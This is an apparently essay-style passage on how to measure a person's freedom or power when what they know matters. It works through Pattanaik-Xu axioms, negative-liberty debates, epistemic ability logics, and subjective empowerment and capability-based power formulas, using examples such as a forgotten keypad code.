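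Write $A \succsim B$ for "$A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$", $A \succ B$ for "more" and $A \sim B$ for "the same amount". The ranking has to be transitive, so if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. The axioms are:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ for any options $x$ and $y$. If you have only one option, you have no choice, whatever the option is.
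- Strict monotonicity: $\{x, y\} \succ \{x\}$ whenever $x$ and $y$ differ. Two options are better than one.
- Independence: if $x$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A \succsim B$ exactly when $A \cup \{x\} \succsim B \cup \{x\}$. Adding the same new option to both sets doesn't change which offers more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three is the one that counts:

$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \geq |B|$$

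We first prove that sets of equal size are tied. Sets with one option are tied by the first axiom. Suppose that all sets of size $k$ are tied, and take two sets $A$ and $B$ of size $k+1$. If they share an option, we remove it from both. The remaining sets have size $k$, so they are tied, and by independence they stay tied when we put the option back. If $A$ and $B$ share nothing, we swap one member of $A$ for a member of $B$ and call the result $C$. Since $C$ shares an option with each of them, $A \sim C$ and $C \sim B$, so $A \sim B$.

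For sets of unequal size, if $x$ is in the smaller set and $y$ is not, monotonicity gives $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$. Independence preserves this strict ranking as we add the other members of the smaller set to both sides one at a time, so adding an option to a set always gives more freedom. Repeating the argument shows that adding several options does too. If the larger set does not contain the smaller one, it still ranks higher, because the smaller set ties with a subset of the larger set that has the same number of options.

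When every action has one certain result, empowerment rises with the number of reachable states. If those states are the options, empowerment ranks situations in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's rule. Their theorem is then an argument for empowerment's ranking in such worlds that doesn't rely on information theory.

None of the axioms mentions what the person knows. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides on these rankings, states that the underlying set of options is taken as given. You could put only usable options in the sets, and under the theorem you would count those. But you would have to decide what Ruth knows before applying any of the axioms.

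If the sets contain physical options but the score counts only usable ones, two of the axioms, strict monotonicity and independence, fail. Suppose one café serves soup and, for those who ask, a stew that isn't on the menu. Another serves only soup. Ruth has never heard of the stew, so she has one usable option in each café. Strict monotonicity fails because adding the stew doesn't raise her count. Now both cafés add a tasting plate that includes a spoonful of stew. In the first café, Ruth sees that the kitchen makes stew, asks for a bowl and learns that she can have one. She now has three usable options there and two in the other café, where the stew comes only on the plate. Adding the same option to both sets has broken a tie, which violates independence. Options can carry information about each other, and a count of usable options has to allow for this.

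Some philosophers reject the all-or-nothing sets themselves. Côté (2020), in *Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom*, makes availability a matter of degree, because a weak-willed person may find some options much harder to pursue than others. As *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) explains, the degree is the chance that the agent can successfully choose the option if they intend to. You then add up the degrees instead of counting members:

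$$|W| = \sum_{w \in W} \mu_W(w)$$

With one random try at the safe, Maisy has a 1 in 10 billion chance of opening it, and she can always leave it shut, so her total is just above 1. If you tell her the combination, it rises to 2. Côté had willpower in mind, but he presents the approach as general, and it handles missing know-how well. It doesn't handle Dotty's case, because she would succeed if she intended to open the door, so the door gets a full 1.

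### The case that ignorance leaves freedom intact

Many political philosophers would say that all this confuses freedom with something else. On the *negative* view of liberty, a person is unfree only when other people prevent her from acting. *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty* (Garnett, 2007) quotes Hillel Steiner's claim that "freedom is a social relation, not a technological one", then argues against him. On the negative view, if nobody is stopping Ruth from claiming her heating refund, she is free to claim it, and not having heard of the scheme is a misfortune that does not make her unfree.

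Ordinary speech gives this view some support. When Ruth hears about the refund, she will probably say, "I could have claimed that all along." She will feel that she has found an option she already had, and she will be annoyed, which makes sense only if the refund was open to her during the years when she didn't claim it.

Stanley Benn gave a reason for saying that only other people can restrict our freedom. He argued that we talk about freedom in order to express grievances and claim rights, so it must make sense to ask what justifies a restriction. That question has a point only if some responsible person could have made things otherwise. For example, a prisoner can ask his jailers to justify the lock, but nobody is responsible for the sea that stops a person who has never learned to swim.

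Another argument is that different kinds of lack should have different names. Kristján Kristjánsson compares treating every obstacle as a limit on freedom to calling both cars and bicycles "cars". For anyone designing a measure, the strongest part of the negative case seems to me to be the practical one, because an ignorant person needs a teacher, while a prisoner needs somebody to open the door.

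 A score that merges the two can't tell you which of them to send.

The view is also less harsh than it may sound, because Garnett notes that most of its current defenders, including Ian Carter, accept that ignorance reduces freedom when other people are responsible for it in the right way. Ruth's landlord may well have made her less free if he hid the refund letter, but nobody has made her less free if the letter never existed.

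### The case that ignorance reduces freedom

Garnett's main example is a prisoner in a cell with a combination lock that opens with 7-3-5-1-9-2-8. The prisoner is free to punch in any digits. Carter holds that describing an action in a new way doesn't create a new freedom, so the freedom to punch in those seven digits is the same as the freedom to open the lock. On this view, either the prisoner is free to open the lock and his captors have failed to imprison him, or he isn't free to punch in the digits, although nothing prevents him from doing so. Garnett finds both answers unacceptable.

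A defender of the negative view could reply that the captors are responsible for the man's ignorance because they are withholding the combination. That would explain why he counts as a prisoner, but it wouldn't show that the two freedoms are the same, since he still seems to have the first without the second.

Garnett's more ambitious argument is that nobody can count freedoms without considering what the person knows and can control. You can divide any movement into ever finer ones, and you can describe a single action in indefinitely many ways. For example, scoring a goal in football can also be winning the match and relieving the fans. Carter deals with the problem of division by splitting space and time into equal finite units. Garnett objects that this makes the sum possible to calculate without explaining what it is supposed to measure.

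His own solution uses the conditional analysis, on which you are at liberty to do something if you would do it if you tried. Nobody can move an arm along a path specified down to the last particle, so nobody has that liberty, and actions can be subdivided only down to the finest differences the person can control. Ignorance limits which redescriptions of an action count as liberties. A footballer's goal might also be the only thing he did at the exact moment an asteroid hit a distant star, but he couldn't do that if he tried, because he wouldn't know when to kick.

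This applies directly to the wine shop, where no single list of states suited both a novice and an expert. On Garnett's account, each customer's ability to tell wines apart determines the list. The argument is weaker as a refutation of the negative view, because many comparisons need only a shared set of units, even if its size is somewhat arbitrary.

Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, defends the related view that being free to do something just is being able to do it, where ability includes both a person's mental and physical powers and her outside resources. He attributes much of this view's influence to the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which concerns what people are able to do or be. He argues that if freedom did not require ability, everybody would be free to jump from the Moon to Jupiter, and everybody's freedom would be infinite. He adds that people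 value freedom partly because it lets them try different ways of living, and they can't try a life that they have no real ability to choose.

Matthew Kramer agrees that freedom requires ability, but he treats *unfreedom* as a separate category, which requires that somebody prevents you from doing what you could otherwise do. There are therefore many things you are neither free nor unfree to do. If ability includes knowing how, opening the safe is one of them for Maisy. This looks like a sensible compromise, since it recognizes that she isn't free to open the safe and doesn't imply that anyone is preventing her.

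Treating ignorance as inability can distort a numerical measure of freedom. Steiner, Carter and Kramer all measure overall freedom by some version of $F/(F+U)$, where $F$ is the total of a person's freedoms and $U$ the total of her unfreedoms. Suppose Ruth is free to do eight things and other people prevent her from doing two more, so she scores 0.8. If she forgets how to do those two things, she is no longer unfree to do them, merely unable, and her score on the plain ratio rises to 1. Kramer adjusts the formula to deal with odd results of his middle category, mere inability, but the example shows the risk of adding knowledge to an existing measure as an afterthought.

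Steiner's position also has trouble with inventions. Garnett explains that, on this way of counting, the invention of nuclear power gave people a new freedom, to generate electricity that way, and a new unfreedom, since the state stops them from building reactors in their gardens. But an invention is largely a discovery of what was already physically possible. If humanity gains a freedom by finding out how to do something, it isn't obvious why Ruth doesn't gain one in the same way.

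### A strategy that works and a strategy she knows will work

Logicians have defined the distinction precisely. Suppose Ruth has two cards face down in front of her, one red and one black, and someone asks her for the red one. She can't tell which is which.

| | Red card on the left | Red card on the right |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the left card | red | black |
| She takes the right card | black | red |

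Every column contains an action that gets her the red card, but neither row gets it in both columns. If $w$ stands for the arrangement of the cards and $a$ for her action, then the first statement below is true and the second is false:

$$\forall w\, \exists a:\ a \text{ gets red in } w \qquad\qquad \exists a\, \forall w:\ a \text{ gets red in } w$$

Here "some action" moves outward, just as the maximum moved outside the sum in the keypad calculation.

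Alternating-time temporal logic is a formal language for stating what agents can bring about over time. In its basic version, an agent can achieve something if she has a strategy that guarantees it, and a strategy may assign a different action to every state. "Take whichever card is red" qualifies, so by this definition Ruth can get the red card. Logicians exclude this strategy by requiring *uniform* strategies, which assign the same action to any two states that the agent can't tell apart.

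A uniform strategy can still depend on luck. "Take the left card" is uniform, but it succeeds only if the red card happens to be on the left. For Ruth to know that a strategy will work, it must succeed from every state she considers possible. If she may peek first, she has such a strategy: look at the left card, keep it if it is red, and otherwise take the right one. This definition therefore accounts for what she can find out along the way, though searching for uniform strategies generally takes more computation.

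The card example also explains a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Anthony Kenny. Kenny can pick a card that is either red or black from a pack on request, but he can't pick a red one on request, or a black one. In ordinary logics of possibility, if "red or black" is possible, then at least one of the two is possible. Kenny concluded that ability isn't a kind of possibility. But his case is what you would expect if an ability means having one action that works in every arrangement of the cards. Taking the left card always gets Ruth a card that is red or black. Both colours are physically possible outcomes, but she can't choose between them because no action always gets her a particular one.

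A rival family of logics, called stit for "seeing to it that", models an action as a particular event at a particular moment. Taking the left card in one arrangement and taking it in the other are two separate events, so the logic needs a way to represent Ruth as doing the same thing in both. Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, add *action types* to do this. An agent has the ability in the epistemic sense if there is an action type available to her that she knows guarantees the result. The types must be things she can carry out at will, such as "take the left card". If "take the red card" were one of them, Ruth would have the ability by this definition even though she still would not know which card is red.

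Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, object that action types have technical drawbacks, and *Doing Without Action Types* shows that a standard logic of knowledge and action can reproduce the same analyses without them. The two sides disagree about the formalism, but both accept that causal and epistemic ability differ. Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues (2025), in *Ability and knowledge*, start from the fact that you can know that you can guarantee a result without knowing how. For example, if Ruth knows that one of two cards is red but not which one, she knows that she can pick a red card but not which card to pick.

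All these definitions require guaranteed success, which is too strict for most situations. Under them, a surgeon who succeeds 99 times in 100 is unable to perform the operation. Degrees of ability, like Côté's, are a better basis for a score.

### Hidden and false affordances

Designers face this problem when someone pulls a door that needs a push. The psychologist James Gibson used *affordance* to mean what a thing allows someone to do with it, such as walk on a trail. *Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) separates affordances from the information people have about them. Perceptible affordances link perception directly to action, while hidden and false ones lead to mistakes.

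| Affordance | Is the action possible? | Does it look possible? | Example | Would a physical count include it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptible | Yes | Yes | A flat plate on a door that you push | Yes |
| Hidden | Yes | No | A cupboard door with no handle that opens when pressed | Yes |
| False | No | Yes | A handle on a panel that doesn't open | No |

A physical count treats the plate and the handleless cupboard alike. It correctly excludes the fake handle as an option, but it doesn't measure the harm the handle does. In a fire, somebody might waste a minute on it while the real exit remains a physical option.

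### Seven tests for a measure

These cases suggest what a measure that takes account of knowledge should do, and each demand has its opponents.

1. Telling Ruth how to do something should raise her score, even if nothing else changes. Steiner would reject this, since nobody was preventing her before.
2. Secretly rearranging what her actions do should lower her score until she finds out. Negative theorists who count ignorance caused by others could accept this when a person is to blame, but not when the cause is natural.
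3. Differences that she can't detect or control should add nothing. Carter would reject this, because his units don't depend on the person.
4. A result that she would get only by luck should not count as if she could choose it. Anyone who treats success as proof of ability would disagree, and so would Garnett's formula if you took it literally.
5. An option that she has never thought of, or wrongly believes is closed, should count for less than one she knows about. The negative side rejects this, but so do some of its critics. Schwarz says that Dotty can open the door, and the formulas of Garnett and Côté agree.
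6. Convincing her of an option that doesn't exist should not raise her score. Neither side objects, because both require that the action be possible. A score based only on her beliefs would fail.
7. Destroying an option should lower her score even if she doesn't know about it. The negative side would insist on this when a person does the destroying. Somebody who equates freedom with what a person can do on purpose would say that she has lost nothing yet.

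To pass both the fifth and seventh tests, a single score must give an unknown option some weight, but less than a known one. If the option had no weight, an assistant could destroy it without affecting the score, and if it had full weight, telling Ruth about it wouldn't raise the score. Côté's degrees allow such a weight but don't determine it, because they assume that the person already intends to take the option. The weight would have to depend on something else, such as how likely Ruth is to find out about the option in time.

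## Can options be counted from the person's own beliefs?

The most direct way to bring Ruth's knowledge into the score is to keep the empowerment formula and change what goes into it. Ordinary empowerment uses the true probabilities of what each action will do. *Subjective empowerment* uses the probabilities that the person believes in:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{subj}} = \max_{p(a)} I_q(A;O'), \qquad q(o' \mid a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,\hat p(o' \mid s,a)$$

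Here $O'$ is what she will observe next, and $b(s)$ is her *belief state*, the probabilities she gives to the possible states of the world at that moment. Her own world model, $\hat p$, may differ from the true one. The subscript $q$ means that the mutual information is computed from her expectations, not from the facts.

If Ruth has never seen the code to the study door, she expects the same thing to happen whichever code she types, so she scores 0 bits. Once somebody tells her the code, she expects it to open the door and every other code to leave it shut, so she scores 1 bit. When her score was calculated from the true dynamics, it was 1 bit in both cases.

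### Objective, subjective and true empowerment

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish three quantities. *Objective empowerment* uses the true dynamics and measures the control an agent could have in principle. *Subjective empowerment* measures the control it believes it has. *True empowerment* would measure what the agent can actually do, which is close to a count of usable options.

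A definition of true empowerment would have to account for mistaken beliefs and for the agent's goals. Empowerment assumes that an agent is free to choose any mix of actions, but goals rule many of them out. Wilson and colleagues use a football example from Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment. A player with the ball can send it almost anywhere, but a player in front of an open goal who wants to score will send it to only one place. They use "potential empowerment" for the quantity that ignores goals and "actual empowerment" for the one that includes them. Actual empowerment is no use for measuring options, because someone who always takes what she likes best would score 0 however many options she had.

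Wilson and colleagues concede that they have no "operational definition of true empowerment", and compute the subjective, potential kind instead.

### A maze with a cue

The example is a simplified T-maze, a standard test in which an agent chooses between two arms. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows which arm has the cheese. Once it enters an arm it cannot leave, and it keeps getting the cheese or the shock whatever it does next.

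At the start, left and right look the same to the agent, since each leads to cheese or a shock with equal probability. The cue shows "left" or "right", also with equal probability. Suppose the agent visits the cue half the time and enters an arm otherwise. The four possible observations are then equally likely, so $H(O') = 2$ bits. Once the action is known, only two equally likely observations remain, so $H(O' \mid A) = 1$ bit. The difference is 1 bit, and no other mix of actions gives a larger one.

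If the agent enters an arm, every later action gives the same observation and its score drops to 0. If it visits the cue first and sees "left", it expects cheese on the left, a shock on the right, and the same sign again if it stays at the cue. These three outcomes are distinguishable, so its score rises to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

The cheese doesn't move, so if you fixed its location before calculating, as Csaky does with everything that determines an action's result, the agent would score 1.58 bits both before and after seeing the cue. But Wilson and colleagues average over the two arrangements even in the objective version, and they set the agent's beliefs to match that average. The subjective and objective scores are therefore always equal in this example, so it can't show what happens when the agent's beliefs are wrong.

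The score still depends on which observations count as different. In the T-maze that comes with pymdp, a software package for simulating such agents, each observation is one of 24 combinations of position, reward and context. Every action leads to a different set of them, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues built their smaller maze to avoid this. They suggest counting only observations the agent has preferences about, but then a designer has to know what the agent cares about, and option measures were supposed to make that unnecessary.

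### Why learning raises the score

The increase after the cue follows from a general result. Let $r$ be the full state of the world and $k$ a partial description of it, such as "somewhere in the north of the maze". The survey by Salge and colleagues gives the inequality

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{free}} \;\le\; \sum_k p(k)\,\mathcal{E}(k) \;\le\; \sum_r p(r)\,\mathcal{E}(r)$$

The left side is the score of an agent that knows nothing about the current state, the middle is the average score of one with partial knowledge, and the right side is the average score of one that knows the state exactly. An agent that can't tell two states apart has to use one mix of actions for both. It also has to blend the two states' results, and the blend never carries more information about the action than the separate channels carry on average. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*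 (2014) likewise notes that an agent whose sensors give it only a rough idea of its current state will estimate a lower empowerment for itself.

The inequality concerns averages, so a particular piece of news can lower the score. Suppose Ruth thinks there is an even chance that the lift in her building is broken. With the best mix of pressing the button and leaving it alone, she scores about 0.32 bits. If she learns that the lift works, her score rises to 1 bit, and if she learns that it is broken, her score falls to 0. Her average score after finding out is 0.5 bits, which is higher than before, even though the news lowers her score half the time.

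The gains can also be very uneven. Csaky proves that any evidence that settles a hidden fact must carry at least as much information as the remaining uncertainty about it. For the keypad, that is $\log_2 10{,}000$, or about 13.3 bits. The first three digits supply about 10 of those bits but raise Ruth's subjective score only from 0 to about 0.05 bits, while the last digit raises it to 1 bit.

### Knowledge that goes stale

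In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) compute empowerment for every combination of what an agent can see and what it believes. Their agent moves around a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. It always knows its position and energy, but it can tell whether a source has food only when standing at that source.

In one version, a full source stays full with probability 0.8 at each step and an empty one refills with probability 0.2. An agent that walks away from a full source should be 80% confident after one step that it is full, 68% after two steps and 61% after three. Its confidence drifts towards 50% until it goes back to check. The score can therefore depend on how long ago the agent last looked, which would be useful when a person's knowledge of train times or passwords is out of date.

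In simulations, the agent that maximised empowerment found one food source and stayed near it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute this to its five-step horizon, which was too short to take the other corner into account.

The agent in this experiment can be uncertain, but unlike a person, it can't be confident in a food source that doesn't exist or fail to consider that a real one might. It knows the map, the rules for food and the reliability of its own senses. It also starts with the right beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence.

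The calculation also leaves out what the agent could find out on the way, because it fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose Ruth doesn't know the code but knows that it is on a slip of paper in the kitchen drawer. She can get into the study, but no sequence she could fix now would reliably get her there, because the digits she has to type depend on what is written on the slip. In the T-maze, likewise, fixed two-step sequences give the agent 1 bit at the start. If it could choose among plans such as "look at the cue, then go to the cheese", it would already have 1.58 bits at that point.

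### Sure of the wrong code

The more serious problem arises when beliefs are false. Suppose the landlord changed the code last month and Ruth is still certain of the old one. She expects the old code to open the door and any other to leave it shut, so her subjective empowerment is 1 bit, the maximum. But if she wants to get in, she will type the old code, the door will stay shut and the keypad will disable itself. A stranger who guesses at random has a better chance of getting in but scores 0 bits.

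An illusion of control therefore counts as control. Telling Ruth that the code has changed would lower her score from 1 bit to 0, even though it would save her from wasting her only try and might prompt her to ring the landlord. The inequality about learning does not apply here, because it assumes that the probabilities in the average are accurate, and Ruth's are not.

Comparing the two scores doesn't reveal the mistake either. Wilson and colleagues note that subjective empowerment approaches objective empowerment as beliefs become more accurate. But matching scores don't imply accurate beliefs. Ruth's objective score is also 1 bit, even though she is wrong about the only code she would use. The scores match because her only error is to have two codes swapped, and swapping actions never changes a channel's capacity.

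Missing beliefs cause the opposite error. Suppose a previous tenant papered over a hatch between the kitchen and the study, and Ruth doesn't know it exists. The hatch is missing from her world model, so it adds nothing to her subjective score, and the score would stay the same if the landlord bricked it up. *Unawareness* means not having a possibility in mind at all, which differs from thinking it improbable. If Ruth suspected a hatch and gave it a 1% chance, the option to push the panel would be worth about 0.005 bits by itself, and a draught from behind the wallpaper could raise both numbers. Without the idea of a hatch, she has no probability for the draught to raise.

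### Why a loss can go unfelt

Alexander Turner has argued that people's feelings about events work in much the same way. In the series *Reframing Impact*, Turner says that whether an event strikes us as a big deal depends partly on what we expected. In an example from *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019), people who had grown up expecting the sun to explode would find it momentous to learn that it won't. The same fact wouldn't affect the rest of us, because we already expect it.

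In the discussion under *Attainable Utility Theory*, a later post in the series, Turner states the thesis that an event feels like a big deal when it changes our view of how far we can achieve our goals. New information alone isn't enough. A taxi driver who doesn't mind where the next fare is going learns something from the address but doesn't feel better or worse off.

The post also shows a maze with a goal tile that becomes unreachable. Turner says this feels like a setback only to someone who understands the rules well enough to see what happened. One commenter in effect described unawareness, objecting that a person with no idea how the maze worked would never have expected to reach the tile and so would lose nothing by the change. Turner accepted the criticism and explained that the goal is reachable at first under the rules of that maze.

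*The Gears of Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) compares felt impact to the temporal-difference error in reinforcement learning, which is the gap between a new estimate of future reward and the estimate from a moment earlier. If an open study door is worth 10 points to Ruth and she is sure the old code will open it, her estimate is 10. It stays at 10 when the landlord changes the code, so she feels nothing. She feels the loss only when the keypad rejects her, perhaps weeks later, and her estimate falls to 0.

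Turner offers this as a description of feelings, not as a score for an AI to maximise. But it differs from the attainable utility formula, which uses the best available policy. Turner says the estimate behind our feelings looks more like a prediction of what we will do. How people make these predictions remains a "black box" in the theory, because nobody knows how to formalise that kind of reasoning.

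### A limited repertoire

Another approach keeps the true dynamics but limits the actions. *Impoverished Empowerment*, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, starts from the idea that an agent's memory limits its empowerment. An agent that knows only four actions can have at most 2 bits of empowerment per step, however rich the world is. Ordinary empowerment assumes that an agent can use every possible sequence of actions, while their version keeps only a fixed number of sequences.

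One test of this used a grid with walls, where an agent can move in four directions. Three moves give $4^3 = 64$ sequences, which in one layout end on 16 different squares. An agent with room for 16 sequences keeps one route to each square and loses no empowerment. With room for only 12, it drops the routes to the four squares that were easiest to reach, meaning those where the most sequences ended. In another test, with six moves and room for just four of the 4,096 sequences, the agent kept sequences leading to squares that only one sequence could reach.

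A person's repertoire is also limited, but it forms differently. Anthony and colleagues let the agent examine every short action sequence and choose which to keep based on their true results. People start with what others showed them or what they found by chance. A visitor to a building will probably find the rooms that many corridors lead to, but this method discards those rooms first. Anthony and colleagues wanted a plausible way to generate useful behaviour, and they explicitly gave up using the resulting number to judge how desirable a state is.

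You could replace the computed repertoire with a list of the things Ruth knows how to do. This would exclude long procedures she has never learned, such as the steps for relighting a boiler. But it wouldn't help with the keypad, because she knows how to type any four digits. Every code would still be on the list, and taking the maximum would still select the right one for her.

### Counting what is both believed and real

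An obvious fix is to count an outcome only if Ruth believes she can bring it about and she really can. A fake handle then adds nothing to her score, because the panel behind it doesn't open. A heating refund she has never heard of adds nothing either, because she has no belief about it. Persuading her that she has an option that doesn't exist no longer raises her score.

But the patch fails for the changed code. Ruth believes she can open the door, and some code would open it, so "open" passes both conditions. The trouble is that the code she believes in and the code that works are different. The comparison has to be between actions as well as outcomes. For a world where each action has one certain result, let $f(a)$ be the real result of action $a$, and let $\hat a(o)$ be the action Ruth would choose if she wanted outcome $o$ and was confident of getting it. The set to count is

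$$U = \{\,o : f(\hat a(o)) = o\,\}$$

and the score is $\log_2 |U|$. If she is confident of no action for an outcome, it stays out of the set. With the old code in mind, only "shut" qualifies, so she scores $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, as she should.

| What Ruth has in mind | Objective score (bits) | Subjective score (bits) | Score with the stricter patch (bits) | Chance of opening the door if she tries |
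|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right code | 1 | 1 | 1 | certain |
| Three of the four digits | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 in 10 |
| No idea of the code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A wrong code that she is sure of | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

The stricter patch gets the last row right and excludes random guesses, because Ruth isn't confident of them, but it still counts a confident guess that happens to be right. Suppose she is convinced that the landlord used her birthday, when he actually picked a number at random that happens to match it. She scores 1 bit, the same as a neighbour who read the code on the landlord's note. The equal scores are fine for an assistant that only has to predict tonight, since both will get in. But if the landlord had picked another number, the neighbour would have known it, while Ruth would still have typed her birthday. To tell them apart, the measure would have to include situations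 other than the actual one.

The hatch behind the wallpaper is also still missing. Ruth has no action in mind for it, so it is outside $U$, and bricking it up does not reduce her count of options. Any rule that counts only the options a person believes they have will have this result.

Partial knowledge causes a different difficulty, because someone has to decide how confident Ruth must be before an action counts as hers. If the threshold is 50%, knowing three of the four digits adds nothing to the count, and the whole increase comes when she learns the fourth. If the threshold is 5%, three digits are enough, but the count then depends on whether she guesses the last one correctly.

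Weighting each outcome by its chance of success avoids the need for a threshold. The open door would get a weight of 1 if she knows the code, 0.1 if she knows three digits and 0 if she is sure of a wrong code. But the weight depends on which action she would take, and her beliefs don't always determine that. If two knobs on the boiler seem equally likely to relight it and only one does, her chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how often she would choose the right one.

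## Can options be counted from what the person would manage to do?

Ruth's chance of success depends on what she would do, so a measure could start from a prediction of her actions. A *goal-conditioned policy* models how a person would act for each goal they might have, including their mistakes. For the goal of getting into the study, it might predict that Ruth will type the old code. Under the true dynamics, the door would then stay shut. This approach needs no threshold for how confident she must be before an option counts.

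The most developed measure of this kind has two versions. Heitzig and Potham called the first "informationally and cognitively constrained" power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). In 2026, they rebuilt the theory on axioms. The second version, *capability-based power*, takes many possible goals and adds up the person's chances of attaining each one if they pursued it.

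### From goals to a score

A goal is a set of states, namely those in which the person would have what they want. "Be in the study" is the set of all states with Ruth in the study, whatever else is true in them. The assistant needs a list of goals she might have, but it doesn't guess which of them she has now. For each goal $g$, her capability $C_g(s)$ is her discounted chance of attaining it from state $s$:

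$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not in } g \text{ and nothing more can happen} \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The average in the last line is over what happens next if Ruth follows her policy for that goal while the assistant and everyone else follow theirs. The discount factor $\gamma_h$ makes slow successes count for less. The formula has no maximum over Ruth's actions, which is what selected the right code in the reachability formula.

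Her power is then

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is a number above 1. Heitzig and Potham prefer $\zeta = 2$, and the examples below use it. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of $k$ goals they pursue scores $\log_2 k$ bits.

The keypad has two goals, an open door and a shut one. The door starts out shut, so Ruth's capability for "shut" is always 1. Ignoring the discount for a single step, she scores as follows:

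| What Ruth has in mind | Capability for "open" | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The right code | 1 | 1 |
| Three of the four digits | 0.1 | 0.014 |
| No idea of the code | 0.0001 | about 0 |
| A wrong code that she is sure of | 0 | 0 |

Being certain of the wrong code no longer counts as control. The formula also handles learning by trial. Suppose wrong codes do no damage and Ruth tries all 10,000 in turn, one per step. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, her capability for "open" is about 0.01. With $\gamma_h = 0.9999$, it is 0.63, and her score rises to 0.49 bits. So an option she hasn't found yet can have some weight, but less than one she knows about, as the fifth and seventh tests required. The weight depends on $\gamma_h$, which is how patient the modeller assumes she is.

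### What do the axioms settle?

Heitzig and Potham derive as much of this as they can from axioms, six of which concern capability. Capability may depend only on the probabilities of the possible courses of events. It is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal and 1 exactly when the goal already holds. In between, it depends on the capabilities the person might have one step later and rises continuously with them. The last axiom is an independence condition. If two situations can lead to the same next state with the same probability, the capability in that state doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.

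These axioms imply that before the goal is attained or lost,

$$C_g(s) = F\big(\mathbb{E}[f(C_g(s'))]\big)$$

for some increasing functions $f$ and $F$. They don't determine which functions. Heitzig and Potham take the simplest pair, $f(x) = x$ and $F(y) = \gamma_h y$, and openly call this a "pragmatic choice". Another pair, $f(x) = x^2$ and $F(y) = \gamma_h\sqrt{y}$, satisfies the same axioms. With $\gamma_h$ close to 1, a goal that hangs on a coin toss would then have a capability of about 0.71 instead of 0.5.

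The axiom about probabilities also implies that what Ruth knows affects her capability only by changing what she would do. If she is convinced that the code is her birthday and happens to be right, she still scores the same as the neighbour who knows the code, because both would get in.

Seven more axioms govern how capabilities combine into one number. The first four force a sum with one term per goal. They require that:

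- the labels of the goals don't matter;
- power rises continuously with each capability;
- a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them ranks higher;
- adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.

Under the fifth axiom, reliability preference, power increases when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This makes each term curve upwards. Under the sixth, discounting every capability equally never changes a ranking, which gives the curve the form $C^\zeta$, with $\zeta$ above 1. Under the seventh, the total power from two unconnected situations is the sum of the power from each, which produces the logarithm.

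Heitzig and Potham express the score in bits and argue for $\zeta = 2$ from symmetry. In a world with $k$ outcomes, a person who fully controls which one happens scores $\log_2 k$. If the outcome is uniformly random whatever she does, each capability is $1/k$ and she scores $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. They interpret the second case as nature having all the power and want its score to be as far below 0 as the first is above it, which requires $\zeta = 2$. This convention is reasonable, but someone who didn't care about the symmetry could choose 1.5 or 3.

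If every capability is 0 or 1, the score ranks situations by the number of goals the person would attain. This is Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, applied to those goals instead of to options. The café example, in which a tasting plate revealed that the kitchen made stew, doesn't violate independence here, because the axioms compare lists of capabilities, and the plate changes Ruth's capability for getting a bowl of stew as well as adding a goal.

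Reliability preference is the most debatable axiom. Suppose Ruth succeeds half the time when she tries to reach the kitchen, and half the time when she tries to reach the study. If her chances become 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.1 for the study, the sum of their squares rises from 0.5 to 0.82, so her power goes up even though she can now rarely reach the study. The axiom also affects what an assistant would teach her. Suppose she has one certain goal, and an hour's lesson adds 0.1 to her capability for another. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.14 bits to her power, while going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.04. An assistant that looked only one lesson ahead would therefore improve skills she has nearly mastered before teaching her new ones.

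### Which goals go on the list?

A single list of goals can suit both the novice and the expert in the wine shop with 500 bottles, although no single list of outcomes did. Suppose half the bottles are red and half are white, and the list contains each particular wine plus two broad goals, "a red" and "a white". The expert can attain all 502 goals and scores 8.97 bits. If the novice wanted a particular wine, she could only pick at random among the 250 of the right colour, so her capability for each is 0.004. When her capabilities are squared and summed, the 500 particular wines add just 0.008 and the two colours add 2, which gives her 1.006 bits. The list is the same for both customers, so the difference in their scores comes only from their policies.

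The result depends on including the broad goals. Without them, the novice's sum is 0.008 and she scores about $-7$ bits. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 theory rules out negative scores by requiring *coverage*, which means that every state belongs to at least one goal, so at least one goal is always already met. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement and assume that no goal has been attained at the start, so in their version power can fall to minus infinity. Even with coverage, the list of goals can distort the score. Heitzig and Potham note that some goals may appear in many more variants than others, and that somebody could manipulate the list.

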